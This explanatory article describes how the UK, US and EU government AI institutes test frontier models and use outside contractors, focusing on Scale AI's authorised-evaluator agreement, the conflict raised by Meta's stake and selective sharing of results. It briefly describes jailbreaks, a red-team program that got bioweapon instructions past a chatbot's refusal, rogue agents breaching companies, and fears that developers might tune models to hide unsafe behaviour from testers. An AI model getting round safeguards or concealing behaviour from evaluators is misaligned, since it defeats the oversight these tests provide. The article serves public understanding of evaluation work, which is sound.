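# Private contractors that evaluate frontier AI models for government AI institutes

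## Government AI institutes and the outside evaluators they hire

A government AI institute is a public body that tests the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. It focuses mainly on capabilities that might help someone cause serious harm. A small number of companies develop frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The United Kingdom and the United States each have an institute, and the European Union's nearest equivalent is the AI Office, part of the European Commission. All three pay outside firms and nonprofits, ranging from cybersecurity consultancies to policy research organisations, to build tests and sometimes to run them.

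### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. The simplest evaluation is a question benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score and compare models. An institute concerned about biological weapons could ask a model a few hundred written questions about laboratory work with viruses and mark the answers against a key written by virologists. Such a test is easy to repeat, but it measures knowledge of a procedure rather than the ability to carry it out.

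In an agent task, the tester gives the model a goal and some tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and the model works through many steps without further instruction. In a cybersecurity task, the goal might be to break into a deliberately flawed test server and copy a hidden file. Agent tasks can be difficult to mark. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake that the agent made on the way.

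Testers also attack the safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a harmful request so that the model answers it, such as presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Even basic jailbreaks worked on the publicly available models that the UK institute tested in April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). But safeguards interfere with measuring dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses a question scores the same as one that does not know the answer. Developers therefore often supply the US institute with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* confirmed in May 2026.

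Studies with human participants measure "uplift", the difference a model makes to what a person can achieve. Researchers typically assign novices at random to two groups and give both the same task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. One group can use the model, the other can use only ordinary web search, and specialists grade the results. These studies bear most directly on harm, but they are slow and expensive, and the method is still unsettled. NIST did not open the first public draft of its guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, for comment until November 2026.

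### Access before release

An institute can test a released model much as any customer can. It needs no permission to test an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for download. The US institute evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 (NIST). A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before the model's public release, when only the developer has it. In Britain and the United States, institutes get access to unreleased models with the developer's consent, under an access agreement that lets them test the developer's models.

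The US institute signed its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that set out how the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to test the models and give the developer feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement mentions no power to delay a release.

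Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then, the US institute had also renegotiated the earlier ones. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including tests before and after release and tests of some models that were still unreleased. The agreements allow for testing in classified settings. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, the White House added a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

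The British government's access to models began less formally. By September 2023 Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised it "deep model access", and at the Bletchley Park summit that November leading developers and 11 countries agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. The AI Safety Institute said in its third progress report, published in February 2024, that it had begun pre-deployment testing. The wording of access agreements matters to contractors because it determines who besides the institute's staff may use a model.

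### The institutes and their names

The UK institute has had four names. In 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, with the stated aim of helping the country adopt safe AI. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September to mark its role in evaluating risk. The prime minister announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, and *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee, described it as a more permanent form of the Taskforce. It has been called the AI Security Institute since 14 February 2025. The new name suited its existing work, since its tests in April 2024 had covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and models acting autonomously.

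In the United States, the change of name came with a clearer change of purpose. The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and its task was to advance the science of AI safety. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would serve as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and research (NIST, 2025).

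The American institute's third name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, probably prompted the change. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI", and defines the new term as covering the same technologies. The centre's new name was in use by 12 October, when it appeared in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

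The remit appears to have changed little with the latest name. The opening items of the 2025 task list, which SSTI, an organisation that follows US innovation policy, published at the time, recur almost word for word in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to:

- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards;
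- make voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples;
- assess American and foreign systems, including the possibility of backdoors in those of adversaries;
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
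- represent US interests abroad against what it regards as burdensome foreign regulation.

The second item mentions evaluators, so the US institute has an express mandate to deal with the firms and nonprofits that evaluate models, as well as with the developers.

The centre has little capacity of its own. AP reported in November 2026 that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, and no permanent director. Two unnamed former officials told AP that staff there had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. AP also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why reports on particular systems no longer appeared. NIST published draft guidance on uplift later in November, so the gap in publication affects results on particular models more than advice on method.

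Unlike the British and American institutes, the EU AI Office is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can fall back on legal powers, while the institutes depend on developers' consent.

### What an outside body can do for an institute

"Contractor" and "partner" cover several different jobs, and only some of them bring the outside body anywhere near an unreleased model.

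| Role | What the outside body does | Sight of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Writes questions, tasks or marking schemes and hands them to the institute | Not needed; the builder can try them out on released models |
| Running tests for the institute | Carries out the evaluation and reports the results | Yes, where the model is unreleased and the developer's agreement allows it |
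| Selling endorsed tests to developers | Tests a developer's model by a method that the institute has approved | Yes, if the developer chooses to submit such a model |
| Administering a fund | Distributes public money to others who build tests | No |
| Supplying computing | Provides the machines on which the institute works | Only if the model itself runs on those machines |
| Unpaid research partnership | Develops methods jointly with the institute | Not as a matter of course |

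An authorised tester is a body that sells endorsed tests, and the institute need not pay it. The leading example is the US institute's 2025 agreement with the data company Scale AI. Universities can provide computing. For example, the British Taskforce helped the University of Bristol and the science department set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer for AI research.

Unpaid partnerships are common in the United States. In March 2026 the US institute joined with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). They signed a CRADA, a research agreement under which a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but may not pay its partner. NIST also convenes an AI Consortium of about 280 organisations, with task groups on areas including testing and chemical and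 biological security. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to judge how much the members have contributed to tests.

It is unclear from official announcements how often contractors who run tests for an institute see unreleased models. The British announcement of 2023 promised access for researchers in the Taskforce. In the American announcement of May 2026, NIST wrote that "evaluators from across government" may take part, and named no one outside government. Neither announcement excludes contractors or provides evidence that they have been given access.

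The access that developers give to evaluators is much better documented. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators that would work inside its laboratories. Apollo has access to some models that OpenAI has not yet released, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six companies told the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In these arrangements the evaluator answers to the developer, which can limit or end its access. Some of these evaluators, including METR and Apollo, have also worked with governments, so it is worth checking whom an evaluator was working for each time it was given access to a model.

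### The first partnerships: Britain's Taskforce in 2023

The use of outside evaluators dates from the Taskforce's first weeks. When its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023, the science department had one researcher with frontier AI experience, and a global summit on AI safety was due in November. In its first progress report, published on 7 September, 11 weeks into its work, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The report named six organisations that would help.

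ARC Evals, the nonprofit now called METR, was to assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on whether their models could replicate and adapt autonomously (spread and keep themselves running without human help). The Taskforce also planned to involve Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and a team at the research organisation RAND in the same line of work.

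Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity consultancy, was to study risks where frontier AI and cybersecurity overlap. Its work was led by Heidy Khlaaf, who had earlier led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on new forms of governance, lent its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, to develop tests of models' effects on society. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and his team were to connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community ahead of the summit.

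Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty joined in October. According to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), their contracts covered how far AI systems can improve human capabilities in specialised fields (uplift) and weaknesses in current safeguards (safeguard testing). Vigilance Security Magazine's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* reported that the findings would inform discussions with civil society groups, governments, AI companies and researchers. The announcement did not specify which firm would work on which question.

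By 30 October, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models. Apollo Research and OpenMined, which techUK (2024) lists as further partners, bring the nine already named to 11.

These "partnerships" took different forms. The Collective Intelligence Project's founders joined the government team on secondment, while Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty had contracts. The September report gave no sum or form of agreement for ARC Evals, Redwood Research, RAND, Trail of Bits or the Center for AI Safety, and it does not establish which of them the government paid.

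## Testing in-house or hiring an outside evaluator

Whether an institute should run a test with its own staff or hire a contractor depends partly on the test and partly on the institute. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The American one has about $10 million a year, but it can call on experts from other agencies.

### Reasons to hire

Some tests need people whom governments rarely employ. One is the study of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Examining them can reveal more than questioning the model does. In January 2025 the UK institute had neither the infrastructure nor the right expertise for this work, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), and most of the people who did it worked at the large AI companies. An institute in that position can try to recruit such people or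 pay a firm that already employs some. The UK institute also lacked access to the weights, which neither option would have given it.

Public-sector pay makes recruiting hard. Staff below senior leadership at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay permanently. An outside firm can pay more and include the cost in its price.

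Recruiting is also slow, which helps explain why the British Taskforce relied on partners in 2023. The science department, DSIT, was still working on the problem three years later. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) mentions a new "AI sourcing function" to bring leading specialists into government.

Demand for tests is uneven because developers choose when to release their models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the UK institute published findings on it six days later. Politicians also add to demand. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want an independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. An institute with enough staff for its busiest fortnight would have too many for the rest of the year, so it makes sense to use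 contractors for the peaks. This works only if their contracts are already in place, because few public bodies could run a tender in six days.

### Reasons to keep work inside

The first reason is secrecy. When the British government negotiated access to models in 2023, it wanted assurances that the developers' employees could not watch its tests. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the tests could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. Under the compromise TIME described, the developers would keep no logs of the institute's tests on their servers and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would enter no classified information. They could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, on the reasoning that a model able to design experiments with the harmless one could also do so with the dangerous one.

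Each outside firm that holds the test questions is another place they can leak from, and some of these firms also work for AI developers. Civil servants don't have developers as clients, though some used to work for one.

In-house teams also build up skills and tools. The UK institute's red team, which attacks models' safeguards, has written a program that sends a chatbot thousands of automated prompts. In a demonstration for The New York Times, the program eventually got instructions for making a biological weapon from a chatbot that had at first refused to give them. The team can adapt such a program for the next model. The institute has also built Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations, which businesses and other governments now use.

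Past results are also valuable because they let an institute compare new models with earlier ones. In joint tests, the British and American institutes found that one version of Anthropic's Claude was better than any model they had previously tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. If a contractor keeps the scripts and the experienced staff, an institute may have to start again when the contract ends.

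An institute that contracts out most of its testing still needs some testers of its own to judge the contractor's results. If a contractor reports that a model failed to break into a test server, the model may lack the skill, or the contractor may have given it poor tools, stopped it too early or set a faulty task. The score would be the same in each case. To find the cause, someone who has run similar tests needs to read the record of the model's attempts and rerun a sample of them.

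### Whether governments can build the capacity

The British record is fairly strong evidence against the general claim that governments could not build enough testing capacity themselves. Supporters of outside testing sometimes make that claim, and Scale AI has made a related point about cost.

The UK institute grew from almost nothing in mid-2023 to having tested 16 models by early 2025, including at least three frontier models that were not yet public. In July 2026, DSIT said the institute had tested more than 30 models and had over 100 technical staff. That staff count excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams, so the institute is probably larger than the "roughly 100 employees" given in press reports. Computer Weekly reported that a minister said in July 2026 that the institute would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, so later official figures may appear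 in different accounts.

Britain paid for this capacity through the AI Security Institute, which gives its funding as £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the government's 2025 Spending Review allotted the institute £240 million, enough for about three and a half years at that rate. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period this covers.

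The institute and its predecessor used outside partners from the start. Even a large team does not settle every question about a model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. He thought some of the necessary experiments could happen only at the developers, at least with the access the institute then had.

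The evidence from the United States is harder to interpret. The US institute has a budget of at most $10 million for fiscal 2026. The joint explanatory statement, in which Congress sets out how an agency should spend its appropriation, gives "no less than $55,000,000" to AI research and measurement science at NIST as a whole and, within that, "up to $10,000,000" to work through the institute (quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*). *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), written by members of the House of Representatives, describes the same split. Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, mistakenly described the full $55 million as the institute's operating budget, although her own breakdown of the figure shows that it is not. There appears to be no published official count of the institute's staff.

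On that budget, the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST. A small government body can therefore test models regularly, but the count is weak evidence of how thorough the tests were. Several evaluations may have covered the same model, and a short check after release may count the same as weeks of testing before it. Staff from other agencies may also have done some of the testing.

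Outsiders cannot easily check the count either. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked two senior White House officials to have the institute resume publishing its findings, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US institute with high-security computing and specialist staff. It estimates that the institute would need $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Britain's annual spending already falls within the range for running costs, so a government can build a substantial testing body if it chooses to pay for one. On $10 million a year, the existing US institute will probably have to get much of its specialist help from elsewhere.

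### Borrowing experts from other agencies

Some of that help can come from inside government. In late 2024 the US institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, whose name stands for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The institute chairs it. The founding members, listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- ten national laboratories, together with their parent, the Department of Energy;
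- the National Institutes of Health;
- the cybersecurity agency CISA and the rest of Homeland Security;
- the Department of Defense, with the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's digital and AI office.

Each member agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they were to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. Their subjects include nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

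The taskforce continued after the change of administration. In May 2026 NIST described it as a group of experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback on the institute's work.

Borrowing staff from other government agencies has clear advantages for the most secret tests. A government nuclear weapons specialist already has a security clearance and knows which answers from a model would be dangerous, and the institute does not need to run a tender. The main drawback is that the institute does not control borrowed staff's time. An agency may want its cyber specialists back just when a new model is causing concern. It is also unclear how many people the agencies lend or for how long. Britain gets some of the same benefit by recruiting from its intelligence agencies. The UK institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence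 agency.

### What a £5 million contract would buy in salaries

The money for a hypothetical £5 million contract could instead pay one person at the UK institute's reported top salary of £145,000 for about 34 years.

That overstates the case for recruiting, because employing someone costs more than their salary. Assuming that employer's pension contributions, national insurance, equipment and office space add 40 per cent, the annual cost per person rises to £203,000. At that rate, £5 million buys a little under 25 years of work, or five people for about five years. With an overhead of 100 per cent, which might be more realistic for staff who need secure premises, it buys about 17 years.

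The calculation leaves out several things:

- **Computing and laboratories.** A contractor's price may include them, and the salary figure does not.
- **Time.** A firm with a team in place may finish in a year what new recruits would only be starting.
- **Supervision.** The institute's own staff must specify the contractor's work and check it, so some of their salaries belong on the contract's side of the comparison.
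- **What remains afterwards.** Employees can work on the next model, but the institute also has to go on paying them.
- **Whether anyone applies.** The money buys nothing if the right specialist will not work for £145,000.

Britain's institute could probably afford more specialists than it can attract at the top salary it offers. A hundred technical staff on that salary, with the 40 per cent overhead, would cost about £20 million a year, less than a third of its budget. Money is the tighter limit in the United States, where a contract of about $6.7 million would take two-thirds of the US institute's annual allocation.

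### Sorting the tasks

A workable rule is to consider first how sensitive the task is, then how often it recurs, then how rare the skill is. Sensitivity comes first because a leaked test, unlike a bad hiring decision, cannot be undone. A task is sensitive if it involves classified knowledge, an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, or questions that would lose their value if a developer saw them. The institute's own staff should do such work, or another agency if they lack the skill. An outside firm should do it only if no one in government can, and then under strict terms.

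For less sensitive work, the choice depends mostly on how often the institute needs the work done. If every major release requires the same test, the institute should employ people to run it, even if it has to hire a contractor while it recruits them. If a task comes up only once or twice, the institute should hire a contractor, particularly where the skill is rare. If a skill is both rare and constantly needed, the institute should hire a firm and require it in the contract to train the institute's staff during the work.

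Applied to typical tasks, the rule gives these results:

| Task | Sensitivity | How often | Skill | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons | Very high | Each major release | Very rare | Experts borrowed from other agencies |
| Attacking the safeguards of unreleased models | High | Each major release | Scarce | The institute's own staff |
| Running a standard benchmark on released models | Low | Constantly | Common | The institute's own staff, largely by automated means |
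| Comparing novices' laboratory work with and without a released model | Moderate | Occasionally | Rare | A contractor with laboratories and participants |
| Writing practice cybersecurity tasks | Low | In batches | Scarce | A contractor, while staff write the secret final versions |
| Checking a contractor's results | As high as the test itself | Every contract | Scarce | The institute's own staff |

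The last row applies to an institute of any size. If the US institute can afford only a handful of technical staff, those staff should specify and check other people's tests before building any of their own.

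## The US institute's agreement with Scale AI

In February 2025 the US institute selected Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale is a San Francisco company that mainly supplies training data for AI models. Scale and the institute were to design tests together, and developers could then bring their models to Scale for testing. The agreement does not appear to be public, and most of what is known about its terms still comes from Scale. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* drew on a press release from the company.

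Scale's research arm, the Safety, Evaluation, and Alignment Lab (SEAL), had worked on evaluation since 2023. Its projects included WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone attack computer systems or misuse biology, and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult reasoning benchmark that it built with the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 the Department of Defense gave Scale a one-year contract to work out how to test the department's language models. The institute had so far tested models only from large companies, and the agreement gave smaller developers a way to have their models tested.

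### The legal form

Scale did not specify in its announcement what kind of agreement it had signed with the institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* identified it in October 2026 as a CRADA, the type of research agreement the institute also has with OpenMined. The institute cannot pay its partner under a CRADA, but the partner may contribute money to the work, according to NIST. It is unclear whether Scale has done so.

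The institute therefore did not buy anything from Scale. Agencies should not use a CRADA simply to acquire products or services, according to the *Contracting Cone*, a procurement guide from the Defense Acquisition University. Designing new tests together is plainly joint research. Testing models "on behalf of" the institute sounds more like a service, although developers, not the government, would receive it. The research plan should set out the division of work. In NIST's standard form, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), that plan is an appendix the parties write for each project, so the form does not show what Scale promised to do.

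There is no sign that Scale had to compete for the agreement. Max Fenkell, Scale's global head of policy and government relations, told FedScoop that the idea grew out of the company's contact with the institute when it was first established. He said Scale could build good tests, while the government understood the risks and could bring people together. The institute was not buying anything, so it had no contract to put out to tender. But its endorsement may still be worth money to Scale, and rival evaluators do not seem to have had a chance to compete for it. In May 2026 Scale's testing services joined a price list from which federal agencies can order on terms agreed in advance (Scale AI and Carahsoft, *Scale AI GenAI Platform and Advanced Test & Evaluation Capabilities Now Available*, 2026). Being able to say that it designs tests with NIST helps a company sell to those agencies.

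NIST does not appear to have announced the agreement itself, though it usually announces partnerships of this importance. NIST (2024) announced the institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* covered the later research agreement. There is no official account of what Scale's authorisation covers, how long it lasts or what would end it.

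### From writing the test to publishing the score

According to Scale AI, SEAL and the institute would jointly develop the tests, in subjects that "may include" mathematics, reasoning and AI coding. These subjects are standard for comparing models, but none directly measures danger. In the same announcement, Scale described an arrangement in which the government creates benchmarks and independent bodies do the technical testing. That would give the institute a larger role in writing the tests than joint development implies. Scale did not explain who would draft the questions, approve the final version or settle disagreements between the two sides about how to mark an answer.

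Scale would run the tests, which were voluntary and open to developers of any size. The company presented the service as a way to test models before release, when developers can still act on the results, but did not say how it would access an unreleased model. A developer might send Scale a copy or give it remote access, with or without the model's usual safeguards. Each choice affects both the model's security and the meaning of its score. There is also no public information on whether the institute's staff could observe or repeat a test.

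The institute endorsed Scale, but the word "authorised" may suggest a stronger legal position than Scale has. Scale did not need the government's permission to test models, because a developer can let any firm test its model. The endorsement also did not oblige any developer to submit a model.

The public record does not show what developers would pay. The institute cannot pay Scale under a CRADA, so the money for running the tests has to come from developers, Scale itself or some other source. If developers pay, Scale has a reason to keep them satisfied. If Scale bears the cost, it presumably expects the work to lead to other business.

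The developer would decide whether the institute saw its results. Scale said a developer could test a model once and, if it wished, share the results with an international network of AI safety institutes, which then had ten member countries. This would save the developer from repeating similar tests for each government. "Results" could mean a single percentage or a full record of the model's answers, and an institute could check the marking only with the full record. Scale also said the institute would use "evaluation data" to inform standards and policies, but Scale did not say whether this included anonymous data from developers that chose not to share.

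Scale's announcement contained nothing about publication. It is unclear whether a developer could advertise a good score, whether Scale could publish a ranking, or whether the institute could release results that a developer had given it. Under its general rules, NIST may keep the results of a CRADA confidential for up to five years, though an older explanation from NIST describes one year as the usual limit, with five reserved for extraordinary cases that a laboratory director has approved. NIST can also give a partner an exclusive option to license inventions that NIST makes during the project. A set of questions is probably not an invention, but a new testing method might be, so it is also unclear who would own the tests.

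Scale promised further details for interested developers "in the coming weeks". None seem to have become public, and no developer appears to have said it used the service.

### What optional sharing does to the evidence

Scale compared its tests to the ones American students take before college. Those students can often choose which scores a college sees. If a government likewise receives only the scores developers choose to send, it will get a distorted picture, even when every score is accurate.

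In an invented example, five developers ask Scale to measure how often their models refuse dangerous requests about chemistry. A high rate is reassuring, so each developer decides to share its result only if its model refused at least 90 per cent of the requests.

| Developer | Requests refused | Shared with the institute? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | Yes |
| B | 94% | Yes |
| C | 90% | Yes |
| D | 62% | No |
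| E | 41% | No |

The institute receives three scores, which average about 94 per cent, but the true average for all five models is about 77 per cent. It also knows nothing about the most worrying model, which answered 59 of every 100 dangerous requests. Testing more models would not help. If 50 developers behaved the same way, the institute might receive 30 reassuring scores, and it would probably be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

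Unless the institute knows which developers took the test, it cannot distinguish a developer that withheld a bad score from one that never went to Scale. If it did know, it would suspect from their silence that D and E had done badly, and D might then share its 62 per cent to avoid being thought to have scored lower. Only E would still gain from withholding its score. Even with only a count of the models tested, without names, the institute would know that two results were missing. Scale has not said whether it would supply such a count.

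The direction of the error depends on the subject. High scores in mathematics and coding help sell a model, so developers of weak models would withhold their scores and the institute would overestimate what models in general can do. Developers would have more reason to hide high scores on a test of dangerous knowledge, so the institute would underestimate the risk.

Repeated testing makes this worse. If a developer had the same model tested three times, with refusal rates of 82, 86 and 91 per cent, it could share only the last result. Scale said that developers could test "once", meaning that they would not need a separate test for each country, but it did not mention a limit on attempts.

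There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to developers. Some would not submit their models for testing if a bad result went straight to the government, and developer E can still use its 41 per cent result to improve the model before release. The scheme could therefore make some models safer even if the government learns little about them.

The loss of information also matters less for the largest developers, because the institute tests their models itself under access agreements and so has their bad scores as well as their good ones. It would depend most on voluntary sharing by developers without such agreements, including many of the smaller companies that the arrangement with Scale was meant to reach.

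### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025, four months after the announcement, Meta acquired 49 per cent of Scale. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) puts the price at $14.3 billion, which implies a value of about $29 billion for Scale. Godoy's Reuters report, *Meta’s US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships*, puts the price at $14.8 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal but kept his seat on Scale's board.

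Meta develops frontier models, so a company whose models Scale might test now owned almost half of Scale. Meta's competitors also had to consider what Scale knew about them, because its customers included OpenAI and Microsoft, and training data can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model. Reuters reported that Google had decided to end its relationship with Scale because of Meta's stake, and that other, unnamed customers were considering whether to pull back. Scale declined to discuss Google and said that its business remained strong.

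These customers were buying data, but the testing service required similar trust, and perhaps more, because a developer would be showing Scale a model that nobody outside the company had used. A developer that no longer wanted Scale to handle its training data would be unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model for testing.

Scale replied to these concerns on 18 June. In *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors*, Lennon and Levinson (2025) wrote that Scale remained independent and would not merge its operations with Meta's. They said that Scale kept each customer's data separate and that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. They also said that Wang would have no part in daily management and that Scale's conflict rules provided for directors to recuse themselves from matters in which they had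 a conflict. Godoy's sources said that Scale would also restrict the information Wang received as a director.

Meta's shares also carry no votes, which limits its formal control and meant that the deal did not require a review by US antitrust regulators. They could still investigate, and Senator Elizabeth Warren said that they should. Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, told Bloomberg that Meta had no "preferential access" and was a customer like any other.

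These safeguards mostly deal with leaks. If they work, Meta should not learn about a rival's unreleased model through Scale, but they do much less to prevent biased testing. An evaluator could mark Meta's model generously, or choose questions that suit it, without leaking anything. Non-voting shares do not remove the incentive to do this, because Meta is an important customer as well as an owner. It has bought from Scale since 2019, and Lennon and Levinson confirmed that the deal would extend that business. The security certificates they cite are evidence of how Scale protects data, but have no bearing on how it marks tests.

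There is no public evidence that Scale has favoured Meta in a test, but an outsider would struggle to detect such favouritism unless someone independent could see the questions and rerun the test. NIST could do this if the agreement allows it. NIST requires that a CRADA present no conflict of interest for NIST or its research staff, but the version of that rule on its website does not mention a partner's ties to other companies. NIST does not appear to have said whether it reviewed the agreement after Meta's investment.

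### The first benchmark, 20 months later

The agreement continued through both of the institute's name changes. The first product published under it, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026. Fenkell told FedScoop that the government chose the subject after Scale asked which area of national security to start with. The 2025 announcement had mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding, so the work had moved towards the institute's later remit, which includes chemical weapons.

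DualChem has 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, in areas such as designing, synthesising and purifying molecules. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could serve legitimate research or help someone cause harm. Earlier safety benchmarks tended to use openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), experts from the institute and elsewhere in government advised on the scope and question categories. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Scale then ran the benchmark on more than 30 frontier models and published the results.

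The models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about two-thirds correctly. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, whose accuracy rose from about 32 per cent to about 48 per cent with a model's help.

That gain is substantial, but it is weaker evidence of danger than it may seem. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but people with chemistry degrees are not novices in the usual sense. Her own article omits the number of participants and whether the unaided group could search the web. If it could not, part of the gain may have come from information available through any search engine. Answering questions about a synthesis is also easier than carrying it out. Scale designed the study before NIST published its draft guidance on measuring uplift.

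The results on safeguards are more novel. Models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such pattern, which is worrying. The models' ratings of a question's seriousness also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A low refusal rate is not necessarily a fault on this benchmark, because many of the questions have legitimate uses and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists.

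Fenkell said that Scale had kept the questions private so that models could not have seen them in training. This is good practice, since a model that has seen the questions can score well without having the skill being tested. But the questions get harder to keep private with use, because they pass through the developer's servers whenever a tester queries a model there, and Scale has now put them to more than 30 models. Neither Fenkell nor Sehwag said whether the institute has its own copy of the questions, which it would need to use the benchmark without Scale.

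DualChem differs from the service Scale advertised in 2025 in that Scale appears to have selected the models itself and reported on all of them, instead of waiting for developers to volunteer. If so, the results avoid the distortion that optional sharing would cause, which makes them more useful to a government. They are not evidence that the voluntary service has ever operated. FedScoop's report on the benchmark quoted two Scale employees and nobody from NIST. When asked about other work with the institute, Fenkell said he could not share details.

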